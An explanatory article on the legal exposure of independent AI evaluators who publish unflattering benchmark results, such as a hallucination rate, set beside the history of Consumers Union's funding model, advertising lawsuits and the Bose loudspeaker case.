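# Independent Evaluators Who Publish AI Model Failures: Legal Protection, Funding and Lessons from Consumer Testing

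## Who independent AI evaluators are and what can be brought against them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model a set of questions or tasks, scores the responses by a fixed rule and reports the result, usually as a number that lets people compare models. Developers evaluate their own models and publish scores at launch. Independent evaluators are organisations, such as companies, nonprofits and university groups, that test models they neither make nor sell and report what they find. Their findings are sometimes unwelcome to developers, who control access to their models and can often afford to sue.

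A test result from November 2026 shows what such a dispute could be about. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra second on the testing firm's overall index and reported strong results in science and robotics. It also gave the model a "hallucination rate" of 59%, meaning that the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A lawsuit over that figure is hypothetical, but the figure is a good example for examining the law because it concerns a named product, sounds damning and depends on choices that another tester could have made differently.

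### Three kinds of access

Artificial Analysis tests the public product. It sends questions through an API, the paid connection that software developers use to build a model into their own programs, and scores the answers. Evaluators who work this way need no special agreement with the developer and can quickly contradict its claims. When OpenAI launched an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 as its most intelligent yet, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared the company's claims with results from Artificial Analysis and another tester, Vals AI, which showed no major advance. The drawback is that these testers see only what a customer can see.

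Other evaluators have negotiated access to material that the developer doesn't give customers, such as a model before release, a version without its safety filters, or internal documents. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the field's independence. This access usually comes with a signed agreement, which may cover what the evaluator must keep secret and whether the company sees the report before publication.

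In an embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The nonprofit METR has used this arrangement. Embedded evaluators can examine systems that customers never use, but they depend on the company's consent more than other evaluators do.

One organisation can work in more than one way. A week before its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it also ranks. The kind of access matters legally because it largely determines what the evaluator has promised. Someone who tests the public product has accepted standard terms of service. An evaluator with negotiated or embedded access has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and the First Amendment offers little protection to someone who breaks one. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that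 the First Amendment did not bar a claim against newspapers for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret.

### How the firm arrives at 59%

The figure comes from a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model under test gets no search engine or documents. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. A second AI model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

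The firm has since revised the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, each model goes through them once, and the grader is GPT-5.6 Luna, itself an OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. If a model gets 2,100 of 3,000 questions right, answers 531 wrongly, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 369, its hallucination rate is 531 ÷ 900, or 59%, even though it answered only 17.7% of all the questions wrongly. A weak model can score well by often declining to answer. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 got 39% right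 and had a rate of 81%.

The November report therefore measured a narrow fact. In one run of this question set, with the model at its maximum effort setting, 59% of the responses that the grader marked incorrect, partial or unattempted were incorrect. If the firm counted properly, that is true regardless of anyone's opinion of the test.

Artificial Analysis chose the denominator and chose to call the result a hallucination rate. It also describes the measure as a tendency to guess. The counts alone don't establish this, because a model might give a wrong answer that was in its training data, and a grader that sees only the answer cannot tell this from a guess. OpenAI also publishes a hallucination rate. Fortune (2026) found that the rate for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for that model at 51%. The two companies'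 figures come from different tests, and both could be accurate.

A reader could reasonably judge from the results that a model bluffs too much for legal research, but not that it is wrong 59% of the time. It would also be a misreading to conclude that OpenAI's models got worse between September and November because the rate rose from 51% to 59%. The evaluation firm introduced version 1.1 of its test in October, and it warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

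### Defamation

To win a defamation case in the United States, a company must prove that the evaluator published a false statement of fact about it, that the statement damaged its reputation, and that the evaluator was at fault. Publication is rarely in doubt, because one reader other than the company is enough.

A developer suing for defamation would already have trouble showing that the statement is "about it". "GPT-6.2 Astra guesses" is a statement about a product. It defames OpenAI only if readers would take it as a charge against the company, for instance that OpenAI is incompetent or deceives its customers. An evaluator who wrote "OpenAI lied when it published 2%" would be making such a charge, and would need evidence about OpenAI's conduct that no benchmark provides.

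Next, where the subject is of public concern, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the statement is false, and small errors do not count if the gist is true. OpenAI would dispute the counts. It could demand the questions and transcripts and look for wrong reference answers or correct responses that the grader had failed. The firm has acknowledged correcting questions in the original set that were ambiguous or had errors, which would give OpenAI a place to start. But it would need to find many errors. For the imaginary model above, OpenAI would have to show that 162 of the 531 "wrong" answers were right just to bring the rate down to 50%.

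A company can also dispute the conditions of a test. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, depending on the software that connected it to the test (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Against the 59%, OpenAI could object that many people use its models with web search, which AA-Omniscience excludes. That is a fair criticism of how much the number matters, but it does not make the number false, provided that the evaluator states the conditions.

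English law is less favourable to evaluators on this point because the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. However, a company that trades for profit must first show that the statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss.

### Fact, opinion and disclosed facts

Only a statement of fact can be defamatory, and courts look at the context to decide what a reader would have understood. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), for example, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had generated a fictitious legal complaint against him. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge relied on the facts that ChatGPT had warned the journalist using it that it could not open the document in question, that OpenAI's terms mentioned inaccuracies, and that the journalist had the real complaint and soon saw that the output was fabricated. Another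 firm, Benesch, reads the case as a sign that courts will keep applying the traditional requirements of falsity and fault to AI companies.

The part of the *Walters* ruling about warnings may give evaluators little protection. Knowing Machines' *Can I sue a GenAI company for defamation* argues that a disclaimer offers only limited protection when a company advertises its product as a reliable source of information. The same reasoning would apply to a testing firm. Artificial Analysis presents its index as more useful for comparing language models than any other metric, so it would struggle to convince a court that readers were not meant to take its percentages as fact. The ruling is also awkward for OpenAI, because a company whose own terms warn of inaccurate output cannot easily deny that its model makes things up. The dispute would be about how often it does so.

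Judgements get more protection. US courts generally protect an opinion if the writer publishes the true facts on which it rests, because readers can then weigh the facts and disagree. An example of this "disclosed-facts opinion" is "GPT-6.2 Astra is a poor choice for unsupervised research", printed beside the 59%, the formula and the test conditions. The protection fails if the stated facts are false or if the writer leaves out something that would change their meaning. It also fails if the opinion implies undisclosed facts, as in "after what we saw in testing, we would not trust this model". In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that labelling a statement as opinion is not enough to protect it, because "in my opinion he is a liar" still implies something that a court can find true or false.

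Publishing the method is therefore a legal defence for an evaluator as well as good science. Artificial Analysis releases part of its question set, and across 86 models the average score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones. OpenAI could run the public questions itself to see whether it gets a similar result.

### Fault, actual malice and public figures

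The fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private plaintiff usually needs to show only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure must prove actual malice, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth. Actual malice does not require ill will, and an evaluator's dislike of a company is not enough to establish it. Later rulings made the standard stricter. Recklessness now means that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of it.

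Suppose the grader had failed hundreds of correct answers because of a formatting fault. If nobody at Artificial Analysis noticed, the firm was careless at worst. But if an engineer reported the fault by email before publication and the firm published the 59% anyway, OpenAI would have a case, with that email as the main evidence. An evaluator also gives the plaintiff evidence of deliberate avoidance of the truth if it receives a specific, credible list of errors from the company, refuses to look at it and then publishes the same figure again.

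Courts have no single test for when a company is a public figure. They look at how prominent it is, how much it seeks publicity and whether it has joined the public debate that the statement concerns. *‘Actual malice’ and product disparagement* (Tannenbaum, 2003) argues that manufacturers such as Suzuki and Bose qualify because they depend on making their names recognisable. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify in a dispute about the abilities of its models, which it advertises constantly, but a start-up with one obscure model might not. The start-up could therefore have the easier defamation case, because it would only need to show that the tester was careless.

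OpenAI would also struggle to persuade a jury that the hallucination rate was a reckless falsehood, because the company has advertised with an index that includes it. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The hallucination rate contributes 5% of that index.

### Product disparagement

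Product disparagement, also called trade libel, fits a dispute over a benchmark score better than defamation does. The plaintiff has to prove a false statement about its product, fault, and an actual financial loss caused by the statement, since general damage to reputation is not enough.

Courts have never fully settled what level of fault is required. Tannenbaum found that most had applied actual malice to these cases or assumed that it applied, but that the Supreme Court had not ruled on the point, even in *Bose v. Consumers Union*, its 1984 case about a loudspeaker review. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argued in 2003 that negligence should be enough because the injury is only economic. But the nature of the injury can also favor the tester. In a 1981 case that Tannenbaum cites, a federal court thought a manufacturer's interest in its product's reputation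 was much less significant than a person's interest in their own, while the public's interest in information was comparable. On that view, a product tester deserves at least as much protection as someone who writes about people.

The need to prove financial loss is probably the bigger obstacle. OpenAI would have to show which customers or sales it lost because of the 59% figure rather than for other reasons. Mowshowitz reported that most feedback on the model was negative anyway, largely because the model misjudged what users wanted. Customers who read the figure in the original report also read that the model ranked second in the world and cost 20% less than its predecessor.

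### Claims about how the evaluator ran the test

Defamation and disparagement claims both fail if the statement is true, so a company that cannot refute a finding may instead attack how the evaluator obtained it.

Breach of terms of service is the simplest such claim. The company must show that a valid contract existed, that it kept its own side, that the evaluator broke a term and, to recover more than a token sum, that the breach caused a loss. Neither truth nor good faith is a defence. Terms for online services often restrict automated use or getting around safeguards, and some software licences contain a benchmark clause, which forbids publishing test results without the vendor's consent. If OpenAI's terms had barred bulk testing, sending 3,000 questions could have been a breach even if every figure in the report was right. Damages for the harm done by publishing the results would be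 harder to win. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), reporters had taken supermarket jobs under false pretences, but a federal appeals court refused to award Food Lion money for the harm done by the broadcast itself because the company had not met the standard for defamation. Even without winning damages, a developer can hurt an evaluator by closing its account.

A claim of unauthorised computer access rests mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The company must prove that the evaluator intentionally entered a computer system without permission, or entered parts of it that were off limits, and obtained information. In most civil cases it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, holding that people do not break it by using access they have for a forbidden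 purpose. A tester with a valid API key is therefore in a fairly strong position, but the risk rises if the company bans the tester. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) an appeals court found that a company had violated the law by continuing to access Facebook's computers after a written demand to stop and working around a technical block to do so. An evaluator that opened new accounts under false names after OpenAI had banned it would be taking a similar risk.

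The company can also sue for circumvention under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It must prove that a technical measure effectively controlled access to a copyrighted work and that the evaluator bypassed it without permission. It does not always have to prove copying, though federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bypass must be connected to infringement. Asking a model factual questions bypasses nothing, so the 59% figure is safe from this claim. Tests that defeat a login or extract hidden software are more exposed. The law is less clear on prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, because those rules control what the model will say and may not control access to a copyrighted work.

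These claims do not depend on whether the findings are true. For that reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured safe harbors, which protect outside evaluators from legal action if they follow set conditions.

### Ending a lawsuit early

An evaluator with a good defence still has to pay for it. Summary judgment lets a court decide a case without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about any fact that matters. Under *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), a judge in a public-figure case asks whether a reasonable jury could find clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, and many plaintiffs lose at this point. But summary judgment usually comes only after discovery, when each side hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. For Artificial Analysis, that could mean handing over years of internal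 messages about graders and doubtful questions, as well as paying lawyers.

Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to stop weak cases sooner. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit whose real purpose is to silence or exhaust a critic. Under California's version, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win, generally before any discovery. If it cannot, the judge strikes out the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. The accuracy of a widely used AI model would very likely count as a public issue. But these state laws vary in strength, some states have none, and federal courts disagree about how far to apply them. An evaluator's protection therefore depends partly on where the company sues.

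### Whether a developer has sued

A web search on 6 December 2026 found no case of an AI developer suing an evaluator for defamation over a model test. Such cases may still exist, because the search was a single query that did not cover news archives. It also would not have found threats that were settled privately.

The closest case it turned up came from computer security. According to TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance*, the video-conferencing start-up MeetingTV sued Koi Security and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, over a blog post that linked MeetingTV to a Chinese espionage campaign. MeetingTV alleges that Koi's AI system made up the connection and that Koi was reckless to rely on it. An accusation of spying is far more serious than a poor benchmark score, but a plaintiff could easily make the same argument against evaluators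 who let one AI model write the questions and another grade the answers. Their best defense would be a record of human checks. Jackson and colleagues had one for the original test. They compared several grading models with human grading and picked the model that agreed with it best.

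## How Consumers Union paid for its tests and survived its early opponents

Consumers Union published many of the product tests that American manufacturers objected to. The nonprofit began work in 1936 and took the name of its magazine, *Consumer Reports*, in 2012. It paid for testing mainly with money from readers, and its rules were meant to stop manufacturers from influencing the results.

### The strike at Consumers' Research

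Consumers Union took its method from an older organisation, Consumers' Research. Derdak's *Consumers Union*, a company history, traces the older group to *Your Money's Worth*, a 1927 bestseller by Stuart Chase and F. J. Schlink about fraud in the sale of everyday goods. Schlink had worked at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency whose testing he used as a model. He first sold a mimeographed list of product findings for a dollar a copy, then set up Consumers' Research as a nonprofit in 1929. By 1933 it had more than 42,000 subscribers.

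That year Schlink moved the operation from New York City to the village of Washington, New Jersey. His staff came to dislike country life, the long hours and the low pay. In 1935 he fired three employees who had tried to form a union, and their colleagues went on strike. Schlink hired strikebreakers and private detectives, refused mediation and called the strikers communists.

The strikers set up a new organization without Schlink. In February 1936, according to Duke University Libraries' *Early History*, a group led by the Amherst economist Colston Warne met in New York and formed Consumers Union. Warne was its president until 1979. Its first director, Arthur Kallet, was an engineer who had written a bestseller with Schlink and then supported the strike.

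The magazine's first issue came out in May 1936 and rated milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings. Talking Biz News' *A black eye for Consumer Reports* recounts that it also recommended credit unions over banks and wrote that Alka-Seltzer's claims "vanish like the gas bubbles in the air". The organisation had 4,000 subscribers and little money, so its early reports covered only cheap products such as fans and hot-water bottles.

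A September 1938 article on men's shirts shows how the testers worked. They measured 52 shirts, tested the strength of the cloth, laundered each shirt twice and measured it again. Then they took off the collars and washed and ironed them eight more times. They listed the shirts by name and price as "Best Buys", "Also Acceptable" or "Not Acceptable". Arrow shirts did better than Manhattan shirts, and store brands were generally better buys than nationally advertised ones.

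### What each rule was for

A magazine that depended on advertising would have had trouble printing that last finding, because the national brands bought the advertisements. Consumers Union accepted no advertising, so no manufacturer could punish it by withdrawing any.

Consumers Union also bought the products it tested, anonymously and in ordinary shops. A manufacturer that knows its product will be tested can pick out an unusually good sample, while an anonymous buyer gets what any customer would get. The rule was a little looser at first. Consumers Union (1938) told its members that it bought samples on the open market "in almost all cases". By 1970 a federal judge could describe it as buying the products it tested at prevailing prices and accepting no samples.

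A tester that relies on free samples has a reason to stay on good terms with the manufacturer, which can stop sending them after a bad review. Paying full price removes that reason, but it is expensive, which is why the early issues covered soap much more than refrigerators. Buying the product also protects testers of household goods better than testers of AI models, because a manufacturer cannot take back a vacuum cleaner that someone has bought, while an AI company can close a paying customer's account.

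The last rule barred companies from using the ratings in their advertisements. Consumers Union feared that shoppers who kept seeing its name in commercials would assume the companies had paid for it. It printed a notice in every copy of the magazine forbidding the practice and promising to take "all steps open to it" to prevent it. Unlike the other rules, this one restricted other people's behaviour, and Consumers Union had to go to court to enforce it.

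### Suing companies that quoted good ratings

By 1970 Consumers Union had brought so many of these lawsuits that the judge in a case about beer called it "another in a long series of actions". The results were mixed. In *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Admiral Corporation* (1960), it won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial, in the Southern District of New York over a false claim that it had rated a product a "Best Buy". The same year another judge refused to grant one against Hobart, which had copied parts of a Consumers Union report into a sales bulletin. Murphy (1961), in *Consumers Union of U. S., Inc. v. Hobart Mfg. Co*, noted that the earlier judge had "almost held" that copyright did not protect those parts.

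In the beer case, the court let a brewer advertise its rating from *Consumer Reports* but limited how it could do so. The magazine had tested 35 beers and put two of them, Hamm's and Coors, in the top class of light-bodied beers. Hamm's advertised the result in several ways. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Theodore Hamm Brewing Co*, Judge Zampano (1970) stopped the company from handing out copies of the article, from claiming that the magazine had rated its beer the best in the country, and from using a picture that put Coors in the third row. He let it go on advertising that *Consumer Reports* had rated Hamm's "first among beers Americans like best".

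In an ingenious defense of that slogan, the company pointed out that the article had said Americans generally preferred light-bodied beers and had listed Hamm's above Coors, although Coors comes first in the alphabet. Zampano left the question for trial. He accepted that a reputation for independence was Consumers Union's most important asset, but he also saw that a rating loses its advertising value within a year or two. An order against any mention of the magazine could have deprived Hamm's of that value before anyone decided whether the company had a right to it.

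The best-known case began with the July 1983 issue of *Consumer Reports*, which compared 18 lightweight vacuum cleaners. The magazine rated the Regina Powerteam best and three other Regina models fair to poor. Regina asked for permission to quote the praise, and Consumers Union refused. In September Regina began running television commercials that quoted it anyway, with an on-screen disclaimer that *Consumer Reports* was not affiliated with Regina and did not endorse products. Consumers Union sued for at least $10 million, and in October a judge ordered the commercials off the air.

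A federal appeals court reversed the order in November, after about six weeks. Timbers (1984) gave the reasons in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. General Signal Corp*. Copyright does not protect facts, including the fact that a magazine preferred one vacuum cleaner to another. It does protect the wording of an article, but the law allows some copying as "fair use", and Regina had taken at most 29 words from an article of 2,100. Consumers Union's real complaint was that the commercials would damage its reputation, which copyright law is not meant to prevent. Trademark law can prevent such damage if viewers are likely to think that the magazine approved the advertisement. But the only evidence of this confusion was a statement by Consumers Union's own executive director, and the court thought the disclaimer was enough.

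Timbers also remarked that Consumers Union had relied on the First Amendment when it was sued in the Bose loudspeaker case. Consumers Union was now asking a court to silence a company that had quoted it accurately. Oakes (1984), dissenting in *Consumers Union of United States Inc v. General Signal Corp*, objected that no earlier court had let a manufacturer use copyrighted test findings in advertising when the owner's whole business was publishing such findings.

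Consumers Union improved its position over the next three years. New York already had a law against using a nonprofit's name in advertising without written consent, but the appeals court had decided that it did not cover an organisation whose business was judging products. In 1986 the state legislature amended the law to cover such organisations. Consumers Union also paid for surveys of people who had watched the commercials. In one, 25% of those who saw the commercial with the most quotations thought that Regina had paid to use the magazine's name. In another, 45% thought that Consumers Union had authorised the use. Regina asked for judgment without a trial, and Judge Ward (1987), in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. New Regina Corp*, refused on every claim. He found that Consumers Union had enough evidence for a trial, but did not decide who was right.

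Consumers Union continued to sue over claims it considered false. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the organization had sued Southern California Buick dealers and a marketing company for at least $1.5 million over a radio advertisement in which a customer claimed that *Consumer Reports* had given the 1990 Regal a very good rating. Consumers Union said it had never tested or rated the car.

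An independent evaluator can therefore expect some help from US courts against a company that misstates its results, but much less against one that quotes them accurately. AI developers like to quote good scores, as OpenAI did with the Artificial Analysis index. The New York law protects only nonprofits, so it would not help Artificial Analysis. But accurate quotation may do little damage. Timbers pointed out that Consumers Union's reputation seemed to have grown despite the advertisements it had failed to stop.

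### The early opponents

Manufacturers did not sue Consumers Union in its first years, but its opponents used other methods against it. Time's *The Press* reported in the autumn of 1938 that no advertiser had ever sued either Consumers Union or Consumers' Research for criticising a product.

One tactic against Consumers Union was to keep it from reaching new readers. In the late 1930s more than 60 publications refused to sell it advertising space because, Derdak writes, it criticised products by name. Time found that only the liberal press would take its advertisements. The refusals are good evidence for the rule against accepting advertising, because publishers too worried about their advertisers to run an advertisement for a product tester would hardly have printed its test results.

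Opponents also advertised against Consumers Union. In 1938 the *American Druggist*, a trade magazine owned by the Hearst publishing company, announced a series of full-page advertisements arguing that the real guinea pigs were people who bought products without a well-known company behind them. The term was a dig at *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, the bestseller by Kallet and Schlink. Eight advertising agencies wrote the text for free, and 20 Hearst newspapers were to carry supporting editorials. In 1939 *Reader's Digest* and *Good Housekeeping* published articles attacking Consumers Union. *Good Housekeeping*, another Hearst magazine, had a competing business to defend because it awarded its own seal of approval to products. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Reports* describes these articles as red-baiting.

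The charge of communism lasted longest. Schlink first made it during the strike, and in August 1938 his vice president, J. B. Matthews, took it to a House of Representatives committee investigating subversion. Matthews's many accusations extended even to the child actress Shirley Temple, and the September issue of Consumers Union's magazine treated them as a joke. But in 1944 the committee put Consumers Union on its list of subversive organisations.

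The listing seems to have done little harm for several years. In 1951, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Nothing Could Have Astonished Me More*, representatives of the Better Business Bureaus drew attention to it, and Ohio schools briefly banned the magazine from classrooms. In July 1952 *The Freeman* published Farrar's *Consumers Union* (1952), subtitled "A Red Front". The same year a librarian in Bryan, Texas, wrote to the American Library Association about a visitor from an "Americanism Committee" who had complained about the magazine and was taking the complaint to the library's board. The association had looked into the charge and considered it "at best, tenuous".

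Consumers Union's officers and lawyers got it off the list by asking the committee to reconsider. Warne signed an *Affidavit submitted to the House Committee on Un-American Activities* (1953). In its *Annual Report of the Committee on Un-American Activities for the Year 1953* (1954), the committee announced that after hearings and "thorough study" it saw no present justification for the listing and had removed it, but it did not admit to having made a mistake in 1944. Two years later a school librarian in Kansas was still asking whether it was safe to subscribe.

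Consumers Union also had trouble with the Post Office, which from the 1940s used an 1873 obscenity law to stop it from mailing a booklet on contraception, according to Duke University Libraries' *Controversies*. The two sides settled by having women who bought the booklet sign a waiver.

None of these opponents had to show that a rating was wrong, whereas a defamation suit would at least have made them argue about the test. The magazine's circulation quadrupled between 1946 and 1950 even though Consumers Union was on the list, but nobody can know how many schools and libraries avoided the magazine because of it.

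### Did subscriptions make it independent?

The figures below come mostly from Derdak, but those for 1938 are from Time and those for 1987 are from Ward. The 1938 income is estimated from membership fees, with 47,000 members paying $3 a year and the other 13,000 assumed to have paid $1.

| Year | Subscribers or members | Income |
|---|---|---|
| May 1936 | 4,000 | – |
| End of 1936 | over 37,000 | – |
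| 1938 | 60,000 | about $154,000 in fees |
| 1939 | over 85,000 | – |
| 1942 | about half the 1939 figure | – |
| 1946 | 100,000 | – |
| 1950 | 400,000 | – |
| 1987 | over 3 million | – |
| 1995 | about 4.7 million | over $100 million |
| 2024–25 | over 5 million | $238 million |

Money from readers clearly helped Consumers Union survive. In 1938 no single person supplied more than a tiny part of its income, so nobody could threaten to withdraw much of it. The publications that refused its advertisements could slow recruitment, but they could not cut off the fees from existing members.

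In 1938 Consumers Union supplemented its subscriptions with small contributions from members and outside help with testing. More than 200 specialists in university, government and private laboratories did most of the work. The consumer groups told Time that much of this testing was free, or done by the government at small cost. Without that help, $154,000 would have had to cover far more laboratory work, on top of salaries and printing. By 1970, Zampano found, the organisation was living solely on subscriptions and newsstand sales, but by then it had a mass readership.

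Subscription funding protects testers from advertisers, but not from their own managers or a new owner, as the history of Consumers' Research shows. Like Consumers Union, it was a nonprofit that sold test results by subscription, and in 1938 the two had about the same number of subscribers. The management of Consumers' Research still broke a strike, and its vice president denounced a rival to Congress. In 1981 a conservative publisher bought the organization, and it moved to the right.

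Funding from readers does not make an organisation neutral either. Consumers Union offered trade unionists cheaper group membership, had a board of labour advisers and published reports on working conditions in the factories whose products it tested. It kept these reports out of the ratings, but Time still described it as strongly pro-labour. Readers can also stop subscribing. About half of Consumers Union's subscribers left during the Second World War, when factories stopped making many of the goods it tested and it had less to report, and the main office had to cut staff.

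Consumer Reports still gets most of its money from subscriptions and takes no advertising. It also receives donations, foundation grants and referral fees from retailers. A grant can influence what an organisation tests even if the donor never sees a result. In 2019, for example, Craig Newmark's foundation gave Consumer Reports $6 million to set up a laboratory for digital products, which presumably made testing them a higher priority.

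The referral fees are harder to reconcile with the old rules, though they give companies much less influence than advertising does. When a reader follows a link from a rating to a shop and buys something, the shop may pay Consumer Reports a commission. The manufacturer doesn't pay it directly, and a reader who buys the second-best vacuum cleaner may bring in as much as one who buys the best. But a review that tells people to buy nothing earns no commission, and some large retailers sell products under their own brands, so a shop that pays commissions may also have its own products rated.

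### Tests of AI products

Consumer Reports has begun to apply its methods to AI. In March 2025 it published an assessment of voice-cloning software, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording and which scammers often use to pose as relatives in trouble. It tested whether products from six companies would let users clone a voice from publicly available audio without proving that the speaker had agreed. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required users only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning without consent harder.

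Whether software asked for proof of consent is a safer finding to publish than a hallucination rate, because anyone with an account could check it. It doesn't depend on a denominator that people can dispute or on a second AI model to grade the answers. The finding does need a date, because a company can change its sign-up page the next day.

In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, published a study of prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart, which had bought the AI pricing company Eversight in 2022. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Later that month Instacart announced that it would end its price tests. Sending a single anonymous buyer, which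 had worked for shirts and vacuum cleaners, would not have revealed the differences, because that buyer would have seen only one price for each item.

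## Bose v. Consumers Union: when a wrong statement is protected

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reported that musical instruments heard through the Bose 901 loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". A trial judge found that this was false and that the engineer who wrote it knew it was false. Consumers Union still won in the Supreme Court in 1984, because the reviewing judges did not think Bose had proved that the engineer knew.

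### The review and the listening test

Amar Bose, a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the 901 loudspeaker system in 1967. Each of its two cabinets held nine small speakers, one facing forward and eight facing the wall behind the cabinet, so that most of the sound reached the listener by reflection, as in a concert hall. The system cost $476. Consumers Union was mainly testing loudspeakers that cost $80 to $150 each, but it added the 901 because it was well known and because Bose made unusual claims about it.

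Arnold Seligson, the engineer in charge, devised two extra tests for the 901. In one, his team recorded a cricket-like noisemaker moving from left to right and asked listeners where the sound came from. In the other, which produced the disputed words, Seligson and a junior colleague, Alan Lefkow, listened to records through the 901 for several hours and noted what they heard. The magazine called both men "panelists".

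The review was partly favourable. Consumers Union wrote that the 901 sounded remarkably spacious and advised buyers to listen to it and judge for themselves. But it also wrote that a violin appeared to be 10 feet wide, a piano stretched from wall to wall and instruments wandered, and that these effects might annoy people listening to soloists. Bose asked for a retraction, Consumers Union refused, and in February 1971 Bose sued for product disparagement.

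### What the trial judge found

The trial on liability lasted 19 days and had no jury. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers U. of US, Inc*, Judge Julian (1981) rejected nearly all of Bose's complaints. He agreed that calling two people a panel was misleading. He also agreed that the article gave a false impression of objectivity, because Seligson had changed the laboratory scores of the other loudspeakers to fit his own judgement. But he found that neither fault disparaged the Bose 901. He considered the rating for sound quality an opinion, and found that no sensible reader would have taken the 10-foot violin literally.

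The remaining dispute was over the claim that the instruments wandered. Seligson and Lefkow both testified that the sounds had moved only along the wall, between the two speakers. Consumers Union argued that its sentence was still accurate in substance, since the instruments did wander. Julian disagreed. He reasoned that a reader would care where the sound went as much as whether it moved, because some movement between the speakers is normal in any stereo system, but a violin that roamed around the rest of the room would be bizarre.

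Julian then had to decide what Seligson had known. During cross-examination, Seligson sketched the movement as a line between the speakers. When Bose's lawyer asked why he had described this as "about the room", he answered, "I don't know what made me pick that particular choice of words", and then insisted that "about" meant what he had drawn. Julian did not believe him. He reasoned that Seligson was intelligent and knew both what "about" meant and what he had heard, so Seligson must have known when the review appeared that the description was wrong. Julian considered this clear and convincing proof of actual malice.

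Bose also argued that Seligson had a motive, because he held a patent on a loudspeaker of his own. A private detective working for Bose had paid him and his co-inventor $2,000 to build a model of it. Julian found that the patent had not influenced the review. Seligson had ranked the 901 higher than the listening panel's results justified, because he thought the panel test was unfair to it. The finding of a knowing falsehood therefore rested almost entirely on the difference between his sketch and his sentence in the review.

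In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of US, Inc*, a second judge, Caffrey (1981), calculated the damages by comparing sales before and after the review. Sales of the 901 ran at 155% of the previous year's level in the first four months of 1970 and at 120% in the last eight. Had they stayed at 155%, Bose would have sold 4,878 systems in those eight months instead of 3,780. Caffrey blamed the false sentence for three-quarters of the difference, or about 824 systems, at a profit of $129 each. He attributed the rest to other causes, such as the review's warning about amplifier power and a cheaper new Bose model, but did not explain why he settled on a quarter. He added $9,000 for the time Amar Bose had spent answering the claim, for total damages of $115,296. Interest and costs added another $95,609.64.

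According to Stereophile, Bose was the first company to beat Consumers Union in court.

### Why the mistake was not a knowing falsehood

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed Bose's victory in *Bose Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Bownes (1982). He was not sure that the sentence was false, or even that it was a statement of fact. But he noted that the article's ratings, laboratory tests and references to "panelists" and "engineers" made it harder for Consumers Union to argue that the sentence was opinion.

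Bownes assumed that the sentence was factual and false, then considered whether Consumers Union was at fault. Seligson's draft had gone to a technical director and then to editors, who changed "around the room" to "about the room". Seligson checked their version line by line, and the staff went over several sets of proofs. Bownes accepted that they could have questioned the wording more carefully, but nobody had departed from the usual procedure to get a falsehood into print. He found Consumers Union guilty of "imprecise language", and reasoned that if this counted as actual malice, a plaintiff would need "little more than proof of falsity" to establish it.

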